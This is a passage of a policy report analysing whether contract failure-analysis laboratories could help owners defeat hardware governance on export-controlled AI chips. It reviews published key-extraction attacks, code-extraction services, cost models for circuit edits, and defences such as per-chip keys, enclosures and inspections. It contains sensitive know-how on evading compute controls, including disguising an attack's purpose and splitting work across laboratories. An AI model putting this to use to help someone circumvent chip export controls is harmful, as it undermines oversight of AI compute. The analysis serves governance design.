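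The secret was held in antifuse memory, which stores a 1 by permanently breaking through a very thin layer of insulation. Synopsys, which designed this memory, had advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that voltage contrast, a routine way of finding broken connections, also reveals the stored bits.

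The team used its own ion beam machine, which lacked a feature that some others have for improving such images. The team needed about three days of laboratory time and two test chips to work out how the memory was arranged. IOActive's company report, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks for all the initial work, and then one to two days for each target chip, which is destroyed in the process.

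IOActive also priced the attack for someone without an instrument. The University of Washington charged commercial users $200 an hour for its ion beam and $165 for staff assistance. If the attacker paid both rates for every working hour, two weeks of development would cost

80 × $365 = $29,200,

and a target chip that took two days would cost $5,840. The real bill should be much lower, because sample preparation takes up most of the time and needs cheaper equipment.

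IOActive obtained the one real price quotation from a commercial laboratory, which was slightly over $3,000 per specimen to cut out a sliver of the chip and image it in a transmission electron microscope. This is the only way to see the broken insulation directly. If each bit of a 256-bit key needed its own specimen, the imaging would cost about $768,000. A specimen may include several neighbouring bits, and the team estimated the cost at over half a million dollars.

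A laboratory quoted a price for this kind of imaging, but the quotation doesn't show whether the laboratory knew the images would reveal a secret, or whether it would have accepted the job if it had known.

IOActive's method can't always recover a whole key, because the memory cells are in pairs and the image shows only whether at least one cell of each pair holds a 1. If a key's neighbouring cells are blank, which the team thinks is likely for many stored keys, the attacker gets the whole key. If they hold random data, about a quarter of the pairs read 0, which reveals that the key's bit is 0. The other bits, about 192 of a 256-bit key, remain uncertain. Error-correction data in the memory would narrow the possibilities, but probably not enough for the attacker to guess the rest.

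For this reason, Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" the extraction, but it still paid the team the full $20,000. It also recommended IOActive's suggested defence of storing every bit of a key next to its opposite, so that all the pairs look alike. IOActive believed an attacker could get around this with a circuit edit, but had not tried it.

The other three winners worked without an ion beam, disturbing the chip's power supply or firing a laser at the chip to make it skip a security check. One of them built his own laser equipment on a limited budget. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the contestants and another security researcher, describes these attacks, IOActive's, and one that uses electromagnetic pulses. Raspberry Pi has since fixed the bugs behind the contest's fault attacks in newer versions of the chip,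 but apparently not the weakness that IOActive used.

### Attacks on more advanced chips

The Xilinx chip has the smallest node of these targets, at 20 nm. There seems to be no published case of anyone using failure-analysis instruments to extract a key from a commercial chip at 7 nm or below.

Phone processors are a natural place to look for ion beam attacks, since they reach new process nodes early and hold valuable secrets. Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2009 to 2021 on attacks that disturb a running processor or measure its emissions. No ion beam attack on a phone's main processor is known to have been disclosed by 2021, and none seems to have appeared since.

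The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that phone processors would resist an attack with laboratory equipment. Evaluators often test smart cards against attackers with specialised equipment, while the minimum standard for the protected area of a phone processor requires protection only against attackers without it, though manufacturers may add more. Researchers may also have left phone processors alone because the work is expensive and the phone's software offers easier ways in. Intelligence agencies would not normally publish a successful attack, nor would companies that test chips under confidentiality agreements.

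Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, reviewed the security of processors that combine several dies in one package, as many AI chips do. They treat reading secrets with failure-analysis equipment as an established attack. They note that most, if not all, physical attacks on systems running language models have been on ordinary single-die processors. They consider attacks on multi-die AI systems "equally realistic", but this is a forecast, and they report no example.

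Researchers also tend to choose convenient targets. IOActive wanted a cheap chip that it could program and could buy without a confidentiality agreement. It could then fill test chips with known patterns, ruin some of them and learn from the results. The Berlin researchers could likewise load their own keys into a practice chip. The attacks would probably take longer than reported on a chip that is expensive, hard to obtain or impossible for its owner to program.

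### Companies that sell code extraction

For a fee, some businesses will extract the program stored in a locked microcontroller if the customer sends in one or two of the chips. Companies in China, particularly in Shenzhen, openly advertise this as 芯片解密 ("chip decryption"), and firms elsewhere offer similar services under names such as firmware recovery. The customer might be a factory that has lost the source code for an old machine, or a manufacturer that wants to copy a competitor's product.

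The advertised chips are mostly common microcontrollers with built-in program memory, from makers such as Microchip, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments. Most are made on older processes, typically 90 nm and above. Prices range from under a hundred dollars for the easiest chips to several thousand for harder ones, and promised turnaround times range from a few days to a few weeks. Some sellers also list newer chips or ones designed for security, usually at a negotiated price.

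Nobody seems to have tested these claims systematically, although it would be fairly easy. A researcher could fill several kinds of microcontroller with random data, send them to multiple sellers and compare what came back.

The claims for older chips are still believable. Academic researchers have independently defeated the read protection on some of the same microcontroller families, and the trade has lasted many years with customers who can check whether the code runs. The claims about recent security chips are much less believable, because a seller loses little by listing a chip it has never opened.

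Even a successful code extraction would not show that the seller has advanced instruments. At the University of Washington's assisted rate, $300 buys less than an hour of ion beam time, so the cheaper services probably rely on known design flaws, simple electrical tricks or older equipment. A seller might also have obtained the code from someone at the original manufacturer. None of the contract laboratories in the mainland count is known to advertise code extraction, so it appears to be mostly a separate trade.

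### Access and skill

In the published attacks, the people who wanted the secret also supplied the expertise, whereas customers of a code-extraction business need no technical skill.

| Target | Node | Instrument | Reported time | Who did the decisive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon security chip | Probably 130 nm or above | Tarnovsky's own, according to Xakep | 6–9 months, then 6–7 hours a chip | Tarnovsky |
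| Common FPGA | 28 nm | Probably the university's | Under 10 working days | University researchers |
| Xilinx FPGA | 20 nm | Probably the university's | Under 7 hours | University researchers |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350 | 40 nm | IOActive's own | 1–2 weeks, then 1–2 days a chip | IOActive staff |

The Berlin team came closest to the division of labour that a hired laboratory would involve, since it combined specialists in semiconductor devices with specialists in security. But the two groups planned the attacks together and knew what they were looking for. IOActive employed both kinds of specialist. Its five authors were the head of its silicon laboratory services, a laboratory technician, a semiconductor engineer and two security consultants.

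Expertise also affected the price. Buying microscope images of each bit would have cost IOActive hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone on its team realised that a routine fault-finding technique would reveal many bits at once. Once developed, the resulting method would cost someone renting the equipment less than $6,000 per chip. A customer without that idea could have paid an excellent laboratory about a hundred times as much.

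A university's staff could have operated the instrument for IOActive, but they would not have known how to interpret the image. IOActive's team had expected the 1s to appear dark, but they appeared bright. The team could tell because it had programmed the test chips itself. One method of removing material gave an excellent surface but changed every bit in the memory to 1, and a hired operator might have considered that sample a success.

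An attack takes less skill once someone publishes the method. IOActive released its map of the RP2350's memory and the software for interpreting it, so the next attacker can skip the three days the team spent on the map. A competent operator with the published paper might now be able to do most of the work on this chip. An attacker targeting a different chip would have to make a new map, and might find that its memory doesn't respond to the beam in the same way.

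## Whether a laboratory could be hired to attack a governed AI chip

The published attacks depended on people who knew what they were looking for, and a customer who hires a laboratory to attack a governed chip must supply that knowledge. The customer must also find an available laboratory that has suitable instruments and will take the job, either knowingly or because the customer has misled it. The work must then succeed on a very dense chip inside a complicated package, and the result must be worth more to the customer than it cost.

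### What the owner would be buying

What a laboratory would be hired to do depends on how the control works. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a location check fails if the chip's owner can read its private key and load the key onto another device, which can then answer from a permitted place. An owner trying to defeat a location check would therefore want the laboratory to extract the key.

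A licensing scheme gives the chip's owner less to steal. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed one in 2024 in which a meter on the chip counts some measure of use, such as clock cycles or data moved to memory, and the chip slows down or stops when the licensed amount runs out. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the issuer signs each licence with its own private key, and the chip stores only the matching public key, which can be used to check a licence but not to make one. Each licence also carries a serial number and the identity of one chip, so the owner can't use it twice or share it among chips. To avoid the limit, the owner has to alter each chip so that it ignores the check, or find a design flaw that lets software get around it.

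### Instruments

A customer in mainland China can easily find a laboratory to open a recent chip, remove its layers and photograph them. Wintech Nano also claims to measure single transistors at 3 nm. But no mainland laboratory publicly claims to have edited a chip at 7 nm or below, so a customer who needs altered chips that still work may not find a supplier there.

Contract laboratories sell failure-analysis work to companies of any size, and two weeks of ion beam time with an operator costs less than $30,000 at a university. The three tiers of attackers in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) are therefore too sharply divided. In that scheme, commercial firms mostly attack firmware and licence logic, well-funded non-state groups add electrical attacks with tools that anyone can buy, and only states have access to failure-analysis laboratories. States do still have an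 advantage in people and secrecy.

A customer who hires a laboratory doesn't have to buy the instruments, but he still pays for the time an attack takes, including every week of failed attempts. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a study of smart-card chips, finds that this time is the main cost of an attack, even though a fully equipped laboratory costs millions of euros.

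### Whether the laboratory would take the job

EAG in California would almost certainly refuse a customer who openly asked it to defeat an American location check. A Chinese-owned laboratory has less to fear, because US officials would have to learn about the job before they could punish it. But Wintech earns nearly 12% of its revenue abroad, and the mainland laboratories probably all depend on imported instruments and parts. A manager who accepted such a job for a few hundred thousand dollars would risk losing those supplies. Most managers would probably refuse a stranger, but they might well accept the job from a large existing customer or a government body.

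A customer could also lie about the purpose of the work. Whether the staff would notice depends mainly on the service. Engineers who image part of a chip's wiring probably wouldn't suspect anything, since nothing on the silicon labels a circuit as a security check. Circuit edit is much harder to disguise, because the operator needs the layout file and has to know what the change should do. The operator would very likely ask why the customer wanted to disconnect part of a chip that someone else designed.

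Dividing a job among several laboratories would hide its purpose from each of them, but it would also create more chances for someone to become suspicious. If one laboratory doing the whole job has a 30% chance of noticing, and each of five laboratories doing a part has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

These percentages are invented, and a customer who hid the purpose of the work better would be more likely to succeed. The customer would still need someone who could combine results from different instruments and samples, and that person is harder to find than a laboratory. A circuit edit is also difficult to divide among laboratories, because one operator has to make the change work on one chip.

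An engineer who notices something suspicious about a job might not refuse it, let alone report it. They may assume that a salesperson has already checked the customer, and in China no general rule requires the laboratory to tell anyone. A dishonest customer may also approach an employee instead of the company. The smart-card study lists staff who break their confidentiality agreements as a separate danger to a chip's security, and no customer questionnaire would reveal that an engineer was doing the work privately.

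### The shops that repair restricted chips

Some Chinese companies already repair AI chips that the United States does not allow to be sold in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), citing two such companies in Shenzhen, reports that about a dozen small companies do this work, mostly on Nvidia's H100 and A100. One company had repaired gaming hardware for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. It handles up to 500 chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers that imitates a data centre. Repairs cost up to $2,800 per card, according to Notebookcheck.

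All three accounts rely on the same Reuters report from July 2025, so they don't confirm one another. If the company repaired 500 cards a month at the top price, it would take in

500 × $2,800 = $1.4 million a month,

though its real revenue is probably well below that.

The repair trade is good evidence that owners of restricted chips in China can buy technical help, and that the sellers are not especially secretive, since they talked to reporters. It is not evidence of attacks, because the customers wanted broken hardware to work again, and the H100 and A100 were not built with a licence check or location lock for a repairer to remove. Repairing a circuit board or replacing a failed part also takes different skills from an attack. It requires patience and good soldering, but not an ion beam or knowledge of what individual transistors do.

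The repair shops make a request to analyze dead H100s look more ordinary, because a repair company has a good reason to ask a contract laboratory why the chips failed. None of the reports suggests that the shops make such requests, but a laboratory that received one would have little reason to suspect an attacker.

### Finding the target without a layout file

A customer who can't tell the laboratory where the security circuit is will have to pay for a lot of searching, because the laboratory removes the chip's layers in one small window at a time. Methods that detect activity in a running chip can narrow the search, but someone still has to recognise which activity comes from the security circuit. A smuggler almost certainly can't do this. A company that designs its own AI chips employs people who might be able to, and it may also have hired engineers who worked on the target chip.

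Some designers of governed chips intend to publish their designs. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed system that seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks how the chip is used. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want the design to be fully open source so that rival countries can check that it contains no back door. An attacker would then know exactly how the processor works, but would still have to get through the enclosure. Publishing the design is reasonable because a layout shared with foundries, suppliers and laboratories is unlikely to stay secret for ten years. The other defences then have to be good enough without that secrecy.

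Open designs would also create legitimate work for contract laboratories. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, and a contract laboratory is an obvious candidate to make those scans. But an auditor looking for a back door may order very similar images to an attacker looking for a flaw. If such audits became common, a request to image the security circuit of an AI chip would no longer be suspicious in itself, and laboratories would need some way to confirm who had commissioned the audit.

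### The chip and its package

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that the small features on AI chips are a defence against circuit edit, because most common ion beam tools can't resolve them. This is right about common tools, but Thermo Fisher now sells an instrument for chips below 7 nm. The argument is also weaker for key extraction, because the Berlin researchers could follow signals without having to see individual transistors, although nobody has published such an attack on a commercial chip at 7 nm or below.

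Petrie's proposal relies more on having many security blocks than on small features. Each AI chip would contain thousands of tiny blocks, each performing a simple task the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. A block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The licence adds to a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

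To use such a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. With 10,000 blocks, that means at least 5,001 edits. Even if each edit worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be

0.999⁵⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.7%.

At one hour per edit and the university-based rate of about $356 an hour, the attempt would cost nearly $1.8 million for one chip. An attacker would look for a flaw that all the blocks share rather than hire a laboratory to do this, so Petrie recommends using several different block designs on the same chip.

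These blocks don't exist yet. Ansari thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once the designer adds protection against electrical attacks. He or she also cites an estimate that controls of this general kind need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely. For the next few years, a governed chip is more likely to have one security processor with a key, which gives an attacker a single target.

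A chip's packaging can make an attack harder or easier. Petrie suggests placing some blocks inside the stacks of high-bandwidth memory, where a laboratory would have trouble reaching them without breaking the chip. Knechtel and colleagues review designs that put the trusted circuits in the interposer, the slab of silicon beneath the dies that connects them. The interposer can also hold sensors that detect tampering. Manufacturers could make it in a trusted domestic factory on an older process, which helps keep out back doors, but the larger features of an older process are easier to image and edit once exposed.

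A good laboratory could probably learn something useful from an AI chip that the customer was willing to destroy. It is uncertain whether the laboratory could read a key and leave the chip working, and it seems very unlikely that it could reliably edit thousands of current AI chips.

### The price per chip

An owner of 10,000 governed chips could try to have each one edited, or pay for a search for one secret or flaw that works on all of them. The following comparison assumes that either approach needs $2 million of preliminary research, ten times Tarnovsky's estimate for the much older Infineon chip. It also assumes that an edit takes eight hours and costs $28,500, ten times the university-based rate, and that one edit in five destroys a chip that cost the owner $30,000. If the search succeeds, the owner spends $50 per chip to install modified software.

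Apart from the research, the cost of each altered chip that works is

($28,500 + 0.2 × $30,000) / 0.8 = $43,125.

| | 300 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips still working after the edits | 240 | 8,000 |
| Time on the ion beam | 2,400 hours | 80,000 hours |
| Cost per working chip if each is altered | about $51,500 | about $43,400 |
| Cost per chip with one shared secret or flaw | about $6,700 | $250 |

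Altering each chip costs nearly eight times as much as using a shared secret when there are 300 chips, and more than 170 times as much when there are 10,000. Editing the larger batch would also keep ten machines running almost day and night for about a year. The mainland may not have ten machines that can do this work, and if it does, their owners would have to turn away other customers.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed prices. If the edit cost a tenth as much, each working chip in the larger batch would still cost about $11,300. The assumption that the research succeeds is more doubtful, because many searches would find nothing. If one $2 million project in ten succeeded, an owner who kept trying would spend $20 million on average to get one success. For 10,000 chips, that comes to $2,050 per chip, which is still far cheaper than editing them.

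Per-chip keys move the owner's costs from the last row of the table towards the row above it. If extracting the key also destroys the chip, as IOActive's method did, the key he obtains can authenticate only a chip that no longer works. Per-chip keys therefore make destructive extraction almost useless to the owner, who needs a method that reads the key without destroying the chip.

Giving each chip its own key doesn't make it more expensive to exploit a design flaw that the chips share. The most valuable thing a laboratory could sell to an attacker is therefore probably information about how the chip works, and one or two jobs might be enough to get it.

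The owner could also rent or buy other chips instead of attacking his own. An altered chip would have cost him about $73,400, including its purchase price. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the same money would pay for nearly three years of continuous use of a similar chip in someone else's data centre. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted users. It added that the American policy of selling H200 chips to China gave buyers there more high-end chips than they would otherwise have. The US restrictions on large-scale remote access that followed in November make renting harder, so an unlocked chip is probably worth more now.

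### Three possible customers

Contract laboratories make little difference to a smuggler with 300 chips, which are worth about $9 million. Altering the chips would cost $12.4 million, so he would lose money unless unlocked chips sold for far more than he paid. Research would cost an average of $20 million per success, more than twice what his chips are worth, so paying for it makes sense only if he is fairly confident that it will succeed. He might buy a finished method, as people now buy code extraction for old microcontrollers, but he wouldn't need a contract laboratory to use it.

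A large AI company with 10,000 chips has $300 million at stake, so $20 million is a reasonable gamble. It may also have chip designers who can tell a laboratory what to look for. The company could buy its own instruments, and US rules don't generally require a licence to sell an ion beam system to an ordinary Chinese firm. But it would have to wait for the machines and then find operators in China, where Wintech says skilled people are scarce. A contract laboratory can start within weeks. Of the three customers, the company gains the most from being able to hire a laboratory, mainly because it saves time.

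Hiring a laboratory would also make the company more likely to be exposed. Petrie and Aarne expect a firm that secretly evades domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because each additional person might become a whistleblower. An outside laboratory adds engineers, salespeople and managers whom the company didn't choose. Exposure would be a serious risk for a firm with business in the United States, but less so for one that already expects to be on the Entity List.

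A state has its own institutes and can recruit specialists without explaining the work. It could use a contract laboratory for extra capacity, or for a technique its own staff have not mastered. Chinese law also gives the state ways to demand a laboratory's cooperation. The absence of commercial laboratories would only delay a determined state. Ansari argues that the more serious danger from states is a back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run without anyone having to tamper with each chip.

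The distinction between a company and a state is less clear in practice, because a state could give its research results to a company. The company could then use them on all its chips without any contract laboratory having seen the work.

### What designers assume about attackers

Proposals for governed chips differ widely in how capable they expect the attacker to be. O'Gara and colleagues use three settings from earlier work by Aarne and others. In the mildest, attackers spend little and are very afraid of discovery. In the covert setting, they spend heavily but still want to hide. In the open setting, they don't care who finds out. A Singaporean cloud company that American officials can audit fits the covert setting. An owner in China may fit the open one once the chips are there, although he still has to fool the check itself.

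Petrie designs mainly against a secret non-state project that has $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and treats a state as the harder case. Such a project would not need to hire a laboratory, because it could buy one. The agreed price for 80% of MA-tek's mainland business is about $227 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Designers who plan for this attacker have therefore already accounted for anything an ordinary customer could get from a contract laboratory.

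Existing chips fall well short of that standard. Ansari quotes RAND's 2024 paper as saying that the security features on Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Those features are meant for data centres where several customers share a machine. RAND also called for more research into whether such controls can survive in an adversary's possession.

The FlexHEG papers raise similar doubts. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that could resist a highly motivated state, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost of doing so for each additional device is hard to estimate. Huizenga's amendment would require the Secretary of Commerce to work out a similar cost, and the official figure will be uncertain if people who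 design these systems can't estimate it.

### Enclosures, inspections and keys

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recommended tamper evidence as a relatively feasible next step for AI chips, and said it might be enough where officials can occasionally inspect the hardware. Most smuggled chips don't meet that condition. An owner in Shenzhen can break the seal without worrying, because no American inspector will check it.

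A tamper-responsive enclosure acts without an inspector. When its sensors detect a break, for example from a change in the electrical resistance of a mesh in the walls, it erases the chip's secret keys or permanently disables the chip. A battery keeps the sensors working if the owner disconnects the power. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers have broken an older IBM product of the same type. These products are small and run fairly cool, while an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Engineers would have to get air or liquid through the enclosure's walls to cool the chip without giving an attacker a way in.

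Repairs are the other problem. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that Meta attributed most of the unexpected ones to hardware. Many owners will have honest reasons to open a server. If the manufacturer seals each chip separately, workers can replace a failed chip but not repair it. If it seals a whole rack, it needs fewer enclosures, but an attacker who defeats one gets many chips. Under either arrangement, the Shenzhen repair shops would lose much of their business or break many seals for reasons unrelated to the location check.

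Inspections work well against large-scale tampering. If a company with 100,000 chips has altered 1,000 of them, an inspector who examines 300 at random, and recognises an altered one, finds at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inspections are almost useless against research on a single chip. If the company has sent one chip to a laboratory, the same inspection has a 0.3% chance of selecting it. Petrie and Aarne also point out that an owner might report a few missing chips as lost.

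Revocable keys limit the damage after an attack. If a verifier receives responses made with the same chip's key from Singapore and Malaysia within a minute, it can stop accepting that key. Per-chip keys make this practical, because revoking a key shared across a product line would also cut off every honest customer. Petrie similarly proposes using different licence-signing keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to agree before anyone can use them. Someone who stole a signing key could issue themselves licences for a whole batch without needing a laboratory.

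Design flaws need a different remedy. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor should stop its chip from working unless the owner regularly installs firmware updates, perhaps every three months. An attacker who had paid for a flaw in the firmware might have only a few months to exploit it. An update can't fix a flaw in the silicon, although it can sometimes work around one. It also doesn't help if someone has already disabled the part of the chip that enforces updates. If a chip can only be monitored, such as one that reports to Nvidia's current service, revoking its key lets the verifier know not to trust it but doesn't stop it from running.
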